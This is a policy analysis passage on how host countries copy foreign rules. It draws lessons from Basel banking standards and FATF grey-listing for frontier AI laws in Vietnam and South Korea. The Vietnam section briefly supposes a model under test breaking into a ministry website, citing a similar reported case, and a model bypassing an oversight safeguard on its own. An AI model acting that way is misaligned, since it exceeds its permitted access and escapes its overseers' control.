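Because privacy law had spread, many countries had an authority with powers over digital companies before anyone proposed an AI regulator. Several of these authorities now make AI policy. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission helped produce the country's AI governance framework and the AI Verify toolkit, and South Korea's privacy commission issued guidelines on generative AI in August 2025, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (2026). According to the article, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are better placed than their neighbours to give such an authority a central role in enforcing AI rules. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not yet implemented a personal data protection law.

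These authorities have already acted against foreign technology companies. Cullen International (2026) compared the laws of 14 jurisdictions and found that cases over location, biometric and children's data often involved companies such as Google, Meta, TikTok and Tools for Humanity, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human. In late 2025 the Philippine commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop, and Thailand's regulator told the local operator to delete the scans of about 1.2 million people. The company was an easy target for both regulators because it depended on scanning devices and staff in their countries.

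Companies that operate mainly online have also changed their practices to satisfy regulators. In July 2024 Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI, and lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. The South Korean commission had new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suspended in February 2025 until the company improved its privacy practices. China does not impose most of the frontier duties, so a host country's privacy authority was one of the few bodies abroad that could make DeepSeek change anything. In both cases, the company could fix how it treated one country's users without changing the model for everyone else.

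A data protection authority can act only where personal data is involved. A model that helps someone design a pathogen may not use any personal data. Stolen weights are a harder case, because a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that the answer depends on the model. If a Malaysian court took Hamburg's view, an operator would not have to notify the privacy commissioner when someone stole a frontier model's weights from its data centre in Johor.

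## What happened when financial rules spread

The EU inspected a country's data protection only if its government wanted an adequacy decision. International financial bodies have been more intrusive. They have written standards for countries that had no part in drafting them, sent examiners to check compliance and, for money laundering, published lists of countries that fell short. Their record is good evidence of whether outside pressure changes what regulators and companies do, or only changes the laws.

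### Capital rules for banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards that have no legal force until a country writes them into its own rules. In 1988 the Committee, whose members then came from a dozen rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank weights each asset by multiplying its value by a percentage that reflects its risk. Under the 1988 rules, a $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted for half and required $4.

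More than 100 countries adopted the standard, most of which had no seat on the Committee. Some did so to help their banks expand abroad, because a bank that wanted a branch in New York or London had to convince officials there that its home supervisor was competent. Rating agencies and foreign lenders also compared banks by their capital ratios.

The pressure became more formal after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. *Governing Finance* (Walter, 2008) describes how the G7 group of rich countries asked specialised bodies to set standards for financial governance and gave the IMF and the World Bank the job of spreading them. Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which all came under intense pressure to adopt Western practice in bank supervision, corporate governance and financial disclosure. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand had borrowed from the IMF and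 had to accept its conditions. The governments adopted the standards on paper but, to varying degrees, did not fully apply them, an outcome known as mock compliance.

That can happen even when the rule is a number, such as a minimum capital ratio. Suppose a bank has lent 100 to companies and has 10 of capital, so its ratio is 10 percent. Borrowers then default on loans worth 6, and the bank has no hope of recovering the money. If it admits the loss, its capital falls to 4 and its loans to 94, so its ratio is 4.3 percent, far below the minimum. If the supervisor lets the bank keep treating those loans as sound, it still reports 10 percent. The law is the same in both cases, and an outsider would have to examine the loan files to know whether the reported ratio is accurate.

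Walter blames the depth of the crisis and the control that families had over many large Asian firms. So many borrowers had failed that honest accounting would have ruined banks, and these families had a lot to lose from stricter governance. Real compliance was therefore expensive for companies and politically difficult for governments.

Host countries would face less of this resistance if they adopted frontier duties, because few local firms would have to pay for them. Indonesian tycoons had reason to fight rules on Indonesian banks, but hardly any Indonesian company would bear the cost of a rule on OpenAI. The exception is weight security, which local data centre owners might have to spend money on. The duties also lack local supporters like the well-run banks and depositors who eventually backed capital rules.

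### Why poorer countries adopted, adapted or ignored Basel

The Committee replaced its 1988 standard with the more complex Basel II in 2004 and added Basel III after the global financial crisis. It wrote these rules for international banks with trillions of dollars in assets. Yet Jones (2020) points out that countries with small banks that have never operated abroad are implementing them. The book, *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, covers eleven cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

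Jones and her contributors find that financial globalisation gives poorer countries reputational and competitive reasons to converge on the Basel banking standards. A finance minister who wants foreign investment can cite Basel III as proof of sound management, and a bank expanding abroad can use it to reassure foreign supervisors. Supervisors also want their peers' respect. In Pakistan, politicians, regulators and banks all favoured adoption. Ethiopia, which at the time kept foreign banks out and directed credit towards its development plans, largely ignored the standards. Angola is the book's clearest case of mock compliance. The title of its chapter uses a Portuguese expression, "for the English to see", which describes things done to impress foreigners.

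Vietnam has adapted the standards to its own needs. Its central bank applied Basel II capital rules from 2020, sixteen years after the Basel Committee published them. In October 2026 it was still phasing in Basel III's liquidity standards, through a circular that also raised the limit on bank lending from 85 to 95 percent of deposits, according to Viet Nam News' *New liquidity rules offer lending headroom but funding pressures persist* (2026).

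Prestige and competition for investment could therefore lead a host country to pass a frontier law even if it would bind no one in the country. Malaysia or the UAE might want one to show that it is a serious place for AI companies to do business. But passing the law is enough to satisfy these motives. Angola's experience suggests that a government trying to impress foreigners will do only as much as they can see.

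### Grading countries on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989, and a 2022 book review in Lawfare put its staff at 65. It has about forty members, but nearly every other country belongs to a regional body that follows its standards.

Officials from other governments examine each country in what the FATF calls a mutual evaluation. They compare its laws with forty recommendations and rate the country on each, using a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. They also visit the country, and since 2013 they have graded how well its system works in practice. The members debate the report before publishing it. A country with too many failing grades usually gets a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the FATF puts it on its list of jurisdictions under increased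 monitoring, known as the grey list, and agrees an action plan with its government.

To leave the grey list, a country has to complete most of its plan. Assessors then visit to check that the reforms have begun and that the government is committed to keeping them. Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco reached that stage in June 2026, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The FATF removed them on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate blacklist.

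The grey list carries no formal penalty. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to listed countries, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers. Many banks apply extra checks anyway. The political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote *The Bankers' Blacklist*, explained why in a talk at UCLA's Burkle Center. Regulators require banks to screen risky customers more closely and fine banks that don't. These fines totaled nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks have no agreed way to measure a country's risk, so they use the FATF's list in their risk models. Customers in listed countries then face more questions, slower payments and higher charges, and some foreign banks leave.

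Morse calls this unofficial market enforcement. The cost falls first on local banks, which then lobby their own government for stricter regulation, something banks rarely do. Their lobbying gives a finance ministry the domestic support that Walter found missing in East Asia.

Morse measured the effect of FATF listing on laws against financing terrorism. In 2009 about a fifth of the countries that the FATF never listed had a strong law, and none of those that it later listed did. Within five years of listing, nearly all the listed countries had one, while an unlisted country had about a 25 percent chance of adopting one over a similar period. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower than many listed countries. Listed countries moved fastest where cross-border banking mattered most to them. Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist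 Financing* (2019) that the mechanism works only if markets trust the organisation's assessments and the countries it monitors are competing for foreign money.

These figures count statutes, which a government under pressure can pass quickly. Morse told the Burkle Center that countries with comprehensive laws have since had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but that she could not show the laws were the cause. There is almost no good data on money laundering itself.

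### How much a listing costs

The largest estimate comes from an IMF paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), which found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when the FATF listed a country. Direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 percent, and other flows, mostly loans, by 3.6 percent. These three figures add up to more than the total because each was estimated separately. The paper used quarterly data on 89 mainly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To control for other influences on foreign investment, such as American interest rates and the country's own growth, it used lasso, a statistical method that starts with a long list of possible control variables and drops those that add little.

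Kida and Paetzold measure flows against the GDP of a single quarter, so their headline fall of 7.6 percent, if it lasted one quarter, would equal about 1.9 percent of a year's output. Inflows tended to recover after the first shock, and some money left before the announcement, which suggests that local investors expected it.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The effect was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade a lot. Countries that the FATF removed from the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of their lost inflows, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild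 relationships they have ended.

Some studies have found no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that estimates in this field are sensitive to the choice of sample. Morse, for example, found that listing reduced foreign bank lending by around 15 percent, using a sample in which only ten countries were listed. When the sample includes all 47 countries that the FATF listed in the period, the estimated fall is about 2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Banks also subscribe to services that profile individual customers, so they may rely on the list less than governments think.

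Even if being listed costs a country little, the list could still be useful, because governments respond to the cost they expect. A central bank governor who has watched foreign banks close accounts in a neighbouring country is unlikely to wait for an econometric study before acting. But that expectation could weaken if enough countries stayed on the list without visible harm.

### The Philippines and Vietnam

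The Philippines has been on FATF lists three times. In June 2000 the FATF put it on an early list of "non-cooperative" countries. Congress passed the country's first anti-money-laundering act in September 2001, but the act required banks to report only transactions above 4 million pesos. The FATF threatened countermeasures, and in March 2003 Congress lowered the threshold to 500,000 pesos. The country left the list in February 2005.

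The FATF listed the Philippines again in 2010 and moved it to a more serious category in 2012. Morse's data show that lending by foreign banks hardly changed at first but fell sharply as the listing continued, especially when the FATF threatened a more serious listing. Millions of Filipinos work abroad and send money home, so the companies that handle those payments became important advocates of reform. Congress passed a law against financing terrorism in June 2012 and strengthened the anti-money-laundering act in February 2013. The FATF took the country off its list that June.

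The 2013 law left out casinos. In February 2016 thieves who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent $81 million to accounts at a Philippine bank, and much of the money disappeared through casinos. The FATF had already removed the Philippines from its list despite this large gap, and Congress extended the act to casinos only in 2017, after the theft.

When the FATF listed the Philippines for the third time, in June 2021, it was by then assessing results as well as laws. Its 18-point plan called for the country to control the risks from casino junkets, give investigators access to information on companies' true owners, and increase prosecutions for money laundering. The Philippines did not satisfy the assessors until February 2025. Passing a statute had been most of what it took to get off the earlier lists, but this time the government had to show investigations and court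 cases. This is the best evidence from the Philippines that FATF pressure changed enforcement as well as the law.

Vietnam has been on the grey list since June 2023. It had passed a new anti-money-laundering law the previous November and had agreed a 17-point action plan. In June 2026 its deputy prime minister signed another national plan to carry out the government's commitments (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent*, 2026). In September the central bank was still drafting rules to add information on bank executives, major foreign shareholders and politically exposed persons to its monitoring system (Viet Nam News, *Central bank plans to enhance monitoring to prevent money laundering*, 2026). In October the FATF kept Vietnam on the list and put it on notice for what Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) call "dragging its feet on reform" in *FATF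 removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

Foreign companies invested a record of about $25 billion in Vietnam in 2024, its first full year on the list. Many are large manufacturers that want its workforce and access to export markets, and their banks can handle extra checks. The Philippines depended more on small payments from workers abroad, which quickly become expensive when banks add checks. A poor grade for AI law could likewise hurt some countries more than others. It might not deter companies that badly want a country's electricity and land for data centres.

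### The shell-company experiment

A mutual evaluation gives the examiners' view of a country. *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, reports a direct test of whether companies follow the rules. A shell company has no real business, and criminals use shell companies to hold money if nobody can trace the owner. FATF standards therefore require countries to make sure that the authorities can identify the owner. In practice, firms that set up companies for clients should ask for certified proof of identity.

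The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 law firms and incorporation agents in 182 countries, randomly varying the emails to see what changed the replies. Some came from a consultant in a country with little corruption, and others from a client whose nationality and work in government procurement should have suggested a risk of corruption. A third group hinted at a link to terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

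Forty-eight percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity documents. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them. When the client offered to pay more, fewer firms asked for certified documents.

The biggest surprise was that firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey were much more likely to comply with the rules than firms in rich countries, including the United States and Britain. Firms in poorer countries also complied more often than those in rich ones. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries before one offered an untraceable company.

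Years of pressure are the most likely explanation. Tax havens depend on foreign money, and the FATF and other organisations had threatened them with blacklisting since 2000. Many responded by licensing the firms that set up companies, so a local regulator could inspect those firms and withdraw their licences. American states mostly let anyone set up companies for others. The FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on company ownership in 2006 and 2016 but never put it on the grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies.

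The experiment therefore suggests that sustained pressure can change behaviour, at least among firms that a regulator can close. It also shows that countries with the power to set a standard may not apply it to themselves. Host governments have reason to remember this when American or European officials ask them to adopt frontier duties.

### Home and host supervisors

Banking also offers one answer to who should supervise a company that operates in many countries, which frontier AI has not settled. In June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, while banks in New York were still waiting for it to pay them dollars. Central bankers set up the Basel Committee within months, and its first important agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for banks' foreign offices. The home country was mainly responsible for the solvency of a foreign branch, since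 a branch is legally part of the parent bank. The host country was mainly responsible for checking that the branch had enough cash to meet its immediate obligations. For a subsidiary, which is a separate company under local law, the host was mainly responsible for both.

Two scandals exposed gaps in this arrangement. When Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed in 1982, neither the Italian nor the Luxembourg authorities accepted responsibility for its Luxembourg holding company. The Committee revised the Concordat in 1983 so that home supervisors would examine a banking group as a whole. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had spread its business across Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands and London, so no single supervisor saw all of it.

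The Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards that strengthened the position of hosts. Under these standards, a capable home authority should supervise every international bank using its worldwide accounts and have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A host that finds the home supervision inadequate can restrict the bank or refuse to let it in. The United States had already put a similar rule into law in 1991. Such rules were one way Basel standards reached non-members, because a country with weak supervision put its own banks at a disadvantage abroad.

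Several conditions made the division of labour possible. A foreign bank needs a licence from the host country, which can withdraw it. Nearly every country already had a bank supervisor, so each supervisor had counterparts abroad. They also had a strong incentive to cooperate, because one bank's failure can cause losses in several countries within hours. Governments changed their secrecy laws so that supervisors could exchange confidential information. Even so, it took three bank failures and almost twenty years to reach the 1992 standards, and lending continued to move to countries with lighter rules.

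Frontier AI lacks most of this. A developer that serves Malaysian users over the internet does not generally need a Malaysian licence for its model, although it or its partners may need permits for a data centre. None of the three American states regularly examines the models, and the European Commission can do so only for those on the EU market. If Malaysia adopted the 1992 rule for AI and admitted only developers whose home authority examines them, no American developer would qualify through state law alone.

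### Which conditions frontier AI has in 2026

Outside pressure produced the most change when foreign banks imposed a cost, examiners had a measurable standard, and officials from other countries checked the result. The East Asian governments after 1997 faced strong pressure and a numerical standard, but outsiders could not easily inspect the loan files. The Philippines faced all three conditions when it was last listed, and it had to change more than its statutes.

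Frontier AI duties are partly measurable. Whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours or published a safety framework is a question of fact. The compute threshold is a number, though regulators depend on developers to report how much computation they used. The quality of a framework is harder to judge. No agreed pass mark exists, and American developers write their own frameworks. A developer could therefore comply as the Asian bank did, by meeting every formal requirement while judging its own risks generously.

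No international body conducts peer reviews of countries' frontier AI rules. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has published companies' voluntary reports on how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, but it does not grade them. A network of government AI safety institutes has tested models jointly, but it has no mandate to examine a country's laws or to publish a list of weak ones. A first round of evaluations would also be awkward, since most governments have no frontier duties to evaluate, and the United States would have to accept a foreign assessment of how it regulates its own companies.

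Markets barely penalize a host country for weak rules on frontier AI. Banks cut ties with listed countries because their own regulators could fine them for handling dirty money. No regulator fines a chipmaker or a cloud company for doing business in a country without an incident-reporting law, so these companies would have no reason to consult a list of such countries even if somebody published one. Customers might avoid a data centre with poor security, but that would put pressure on its operator, not the government. The nearest substitute for market pressure is US control over exports of advanced chips, which can make a host accept conditions quickly but depends on one government's priorities.

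## How Vietnam, South Korea and Malaysia handled frontier duties

There is no AI equivalent of the FATF, so each host government decides which foreign duties to copy. Three Asian governments have published enough to allow a line-by-line comparison of their rules. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, South Korea's has been in force since January 2026, and Malaysia consulted on a bill in July 2026. South Korea, a borderline case as a host country, is the only one of the three with a compute threshold in force.

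### What Vietnam copied

Vietnam wrote its law quickly. The government assigned the drafting to the Ministry of Science and Technology in late August 2025, and the ministry published a first draft at the end of September and a second on 10 October. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the first draft drew heavily on EU concepts, including separate rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

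The second version, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), copied the EU Act closely. Its Article 22 listed the four obligations in Article 55 of the EU Act in the same order, with the same references to standardised evaluation methods and adversarial testing. Its definition of systemic risk was also close to the EU's.

A model could enter the systemic-risk class if it had high-impact capabilities, if its scale or computing power passed a threshold that the government would set, or if a National AI Commission chaired by the prime minister designated it. A provider whose model met either of the first two tests would have had to notify the authorities before release, but could have argued that the model carried no systemic risk. Officials could have ordered the provider to reduce a risk, suspended the model, or banned it from the Vietnamese market.

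Developers of less capable general-purpose models would have had lighter duties. They would have had to assess risks, publish basic information about them and the controls in place, keep technical records, and give companies building on the model the documents and tools needed to obey the law.

The EU requires a provider to protect a model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. The Vietnamese draft replaced the infrastructure with algorithms and related data, so the clause no longer mentioned the data centers where copies of the weights might be stored, an omission that matters to a country hosting compute.

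For the most capable models, the October draft therefore included four of the six frontier duties: risk assessment, testing, incident reporting and security. The public information about risks and controls would not have amounted to a full safety framework. The draft's rules on general-purpose models did not include an independent audit.

### What the law kept

In November the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, presented the National Assembly with a bill of 36 articles, down from at least 56 in October. By 25 November a new draft had cut the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Dinh's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (2025), written for the regulatory news service MLex. On 10 December, 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

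The result, Law 134/2025/QH15, took effect on 1 March 2026. The table compares the October draft with *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the English translation from VGP, the government news service.

| | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Activities in Vietnam, or affecting users and organisations there | Activities in Vietnam, including those of foreign companies |
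| General-purpose models | Duties on developers and providers | Something for the state to build and fund |
| Systemic-risk models | Threshold, or designation by a national commission | No such class |
| Risk assessment | All general-purpose models, with continuous risk management for systemic-risk models | Risk management for high-risk systems |
| Testing | Evaluation and adversarial testing of systemic-risk models | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems |
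| Serious incidents | Notification for all systems, plus a separate reporting duty for systemic-risk models | Notification for all systems |
| Security | High level of cybersecurity for systemic-risk models | General duty to keep systems safe and secure |
| Power to withdraw | Suspend, recall or ban a model | Suspend or recall a system |

The words "general-purpose" now appear in only two articles. Under Article 16 the state invests in general-purpose models as part of the national AI infrastructure, and under Article 18 it prioritizes research on them. Articles 26 to 35, which cover ethics, inspections, penalties and the transition, place no duty on the companies that make these models. The ethics framework in Article 26 is voluntary.

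The requirement to report incidents was kept. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system and notify the authorities when a serious incident occurs. No other article imposes an operating duty of this kind on developers by name. The clause comes from a general rule in the October draft that covered every AI system. Everything the drafters had modelled on Article 55 was dropped, including the separate reporting duty for systemic-risk models.

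Vietnam's surviving duty is broader than California's in one respect. Vietnam defines a serious incident as an event that causes, or risks causing, significant harm to people, property, cybersecurity or public order, among other things. On a plain reading, this would include a near miss during a system's operation in Vietnam. California requires a report of a loss of control only after a death or injury.

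The rules on high-risk systems also survived. A provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep records and make human intervention possible. Some systems need a certificate from an outside body before use, while providers may assess the others themselves. These duties depend on how people use a system, so they would apply to a listed medical product but not to the general-purpose model underneath it.

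Article 7 forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify the mechanisms that let people oversee and control an AI system. It bans conduct by people and organisations, not loss of control itself. It would apply to an operator who switched off a required safeguard, but would be much harder to use against a developer whose model bypassed one on its own, unless the developer had intended or hidden this.

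The law kept almost nothing on weight security. It mentions "parameter sets" mainly to exempt companies from disclosing them when they explain a system to officials. A provider can share liability for damage if it is at fault for letting an intruder compromise its system, which gives it some reason to guard the system, but no one has to meet a security standard for the weights.

The law also dropped a protection in the October draft that would have entitled Vietnamese firms building on foreign models to documents and evaluation results from the models' developers. Under the law, a Vietnamese firm with a high-risk product must still compile a technical dossier, but it has to arrange the developer's help by contract. Laufer and colleagues warned about this arrangement, which puts obligations on the firm building on a model and almost none on the model's developer.

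The law's narrower reach could matter as much as the missing duties. Suppose a company in California tested an unreleased model and the model broke into a Vietnamese ministry's website, much as OpenAI's did with the Medicare portal. The October draft covered activities abroad that affected organisations in Vietnam. It exempted internal testing only if the testing had no effect on outsiders, so the company would have lost the exemption. The law instead covers foreign companies "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam", so the company could argue that it was doing nothing there.

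### Who asked for the cuts

None of the Vietnamese companies whose comments are public asked the government to delete the duties on developers. Two of them submitted papers to a workshop held by the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry on 15 October.

Lexcomm Vietnam's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) proposed that Vietnam identify systemic-risk models the way the EU does, which the law firm described as an international standard. The firm also asked for developers of general-purpose models to get as much time to prepare as providers of high-risk systems. In both suggestions, it assumed that the duties would stay.

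The other paper came from FPT Software, a large Vietnamese technology company. In *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, Trần (2025), the company's chief adviser on responsible AI, worried that requiring providers and importers to classify their own systems would add a heavy burden. Trần's remedy, though, was to place more obligations on developers, so that responsibility would extend across the whole supply chain. FPT had a commercial interest in this, because a company that adapts other people's models is better off if the developers share the work of compliance.

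Foreign industry wanted rules closer to those in the final law. In its submission of 20 October, *Vietnam* (2025), the software industry association BSA urged the ministry to concentrate obligations on high-risk systems and drop the requirement to keep data in the country. The November draft did both, cutting the duties on general-purpose models and removing data localisation. It also removed a registration requirement for foreign providers. *AI ambitions test Vietnam's balance between innovation, state control* (Yoo and Dinh, 2025) reports that experts had warned that the original provisions could discourage foreign investment.

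Parliament was pushing in the same direction for its own reasons. Ninh (2025) reported in *Developing the Law on Artificial Intelligence* that the Committee on Science, Technology and Environment wanted fewer detailed requirements before a system reached the market and a strong shift towards supervision afterwards. The minister described the bill as a framework law, a short statute that leaves the details to decrees. The ministry cut some twenty articles in six weeks, and it would probably have removed many of them even if foreign companies had not complained.

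There is good evidence of what foreign software companies asked for, and the government gave them much of it. That does not prove that they caused the cut. The best explanation is that their requests and the legislature's wish for a short, growth-friendly law both favoured cutting the frontier duties, while no organised group in Vietnam had a strong reason to defend them. FPT came closest to having one, but its concern was how the paperwork was divided.

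The clearest lobbying on general-purpose models came after the law passed. On 20 May 2026 five American business groups, including BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to Prime Minister Lê Minh Hưng about the law's implementing decree. In BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), the groups asked Vietnam to confirm that general-purpose AI is neither high-risk nor medium-risk unless someone uses it in a high-risk or medium-risk way. They also opposed using computing power to decide which systems are risky.

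The groups tied these requests to trade, reminding the prime minister that the United States and Vietnam had agreed in October 2025 to work on reducing trade barriers and warning that burdensome AI rules could cause "avoidable friction". The letter came six months after the duties were cut, so it can't explain the cut, but it does show the kind of pressure a government in Hanoi should expect if it tries to restore them.

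### What the 2026 decrees added

The government filled in the details with Decree 142, issued on 7 May 2026. Companies must classify AI systems by risk, but they need not classify a general-purpose model unless it is a component of a particular system, according to the Vietnamese website index.vn. A developer could therefore train and store a very capable model in Vietnam and not have to classify it until it became part of a product.

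Vietnam's decree requires companies to send a preliminary report within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident and within five working days for other incidents, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins describes the categories differently, with 72 hours for urgent incidents, five working days for other serious ones, and a follow-up report within 15 days. It also says the deadlines bind providers and deployers, whereas the law itself names developers and providers.

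This discrepancy makes little difference for the largest companies. OpenAI, for example, develops ChatGPT and offers it under its own name, so it would be both a developer and a provider. Vietnam has thus written a frontier duty into binding law, with a deadline as short as New York's, at least for the most urgent cases. Schwab and colleagues found no such duty on AI providers in force outside the EU, but their sample did not include Vietnam.

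Enforcement is less advanced. The November draft would have allowed fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide revenue for companies that repeatedly broke the rules on prohibited systems, but the law contains no figures and leaves penalties to the government. Baker McKenzie explained when the first draft appeared that officials cannot impose fines without a separate decree. Most systems in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027.

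Vietnam's detailed work has gone into high-risk systems. A prime ministerial decision listing them in six sectors took effect on 15 August, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The science ministry leads on AI, whereas companies answer to the Ministry of Public Security on data protection. Foreign developers will probably find it easier to report incidents to a science ministry than to the police, though other ministries retain powers in their own fields.

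### South Korea's safety duty

Unlike Vietnam, South Korea kept a special duty for the most powerful AI, but it set the conditions so high and the penalty so low that the duty has had little effect.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by government decree. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

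South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. It also lets the minister add criteria based on how advanced and how risky the technology is, so passing the threshold does not automatically bring a system under Article 32. When the Act took effect, no Korean company was thought to have trained a model that large, so the duty would fall almost entirely on foreign developers.

The Korean Act reaches foreign AI companies fairly well. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, much like the language Vietnam dropped. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local agent if it is large enough, for example if it averages a million Korean users a day. The agent submits the Article 32 results and serves as the ministry's local contact.

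Article 32 requires less of a company than Article 55 of the EU Act. A company must be ready to respond to incidents but does not have to report each one to the government by a deadline. It must send its risk management results to the ministry but does not have to publish a safety framework. It has no specific duty to secure model weights. The provision on outside verification covers high-impact uses and requires only that companies make an effort to obtain it.

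The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, or about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. A company that neglects Article 32 can be fined only if the ministry finds the breach and orders a correction, and the company ignores the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027 or later.

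A small fine may still have some effect, because a developer that defies a ministry's order risks bad publicity and trouble with its other business in the country. Korean regulators can also be persistent, as the privacy commission was with DeepSeek. But that commission was enforcing a law with larger penalties and had a specific complaint about Korean users' data. The science ministry would have to rely on information supplied by a foreign company to argue that the company had managed a catastrophic risk badly.

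Bills to amend the Act followed in 2026. One would let the state designate models as dangerous even if they fall below the compute threshold. Vietnam's October draft also had both a threshold and a power to designate. The EU has both too, and its Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as carrying systemic risk.

Designating models as dangerous would place a much heavier burden on the Korean government than counting operations, which needs only one number from the developer. Officials would need evidence of what a model can do, and they would have to defend their judgement against a company with better information and expensive lawyers. South Korea is better placed than most hosts because it has an AI safety institute that could do some of the testing. The bill would achieve little, though, if the maximum fine stayed at 30 million won.

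### When a copied threshold misses its target

The 10²⁶ figure comes from the United States, where President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. It was then above the estimated training compute of any released model, so it was meant to cover the next generation of models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used the same figure, and it later appeared in all three state laws and the Korean decree.

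On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that undermine this choice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and said public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

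A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2024, and better methods cut that requirement to a quarter each year. In 2025 a developer needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is already below the Korean and American thresholds. In 2026 it needs about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold too, although the capability is just as dangerous.

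Developers use much of the gain to make better models, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some of the largest models from Anthropic or its competitors may well exceed 10²⁶. His statement covers only one company, but that company makes some of the strongest models in the world. Most of its 2026 releases do not reach the threshold, so the threshold cannot reliably show which models are dangerous.

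The consequences differ between the place that wrote the number and the place that copied it.

In California, a company that passes the revenue test and has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework. The framework has to cover only the company's frontier models, and the duty to report incidents applies only to those models. But Anthropic or OpenAI would be unlikely to write a separate, weaker policy for a model nearly as capable as its largest. California's technology department must also recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027.

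South Korea applied the duty to individual systems and did not copy the revenue test. Article 32 would not apply to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it was. No Korean model is above the threshold and most of the 2026 Claude models are below it, so the article may cover a handful of foreign systems or none. The ministry would struggle to determine which systems it covers, if any, because companies seldom publish their training compute and outside estimates have proved unreliable.

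The American business groups criticised compute thresholds in their letter to Hanoi because a threshold might catch harmless systems. Kaplan's figures suggest the opposite problem, that a threshold might catch too few systems. Vietnam was still free to choose a number when it removed its systemic-risk class. If it had chosen 10²⁶, the full set of duties would have applied to almost nothing.

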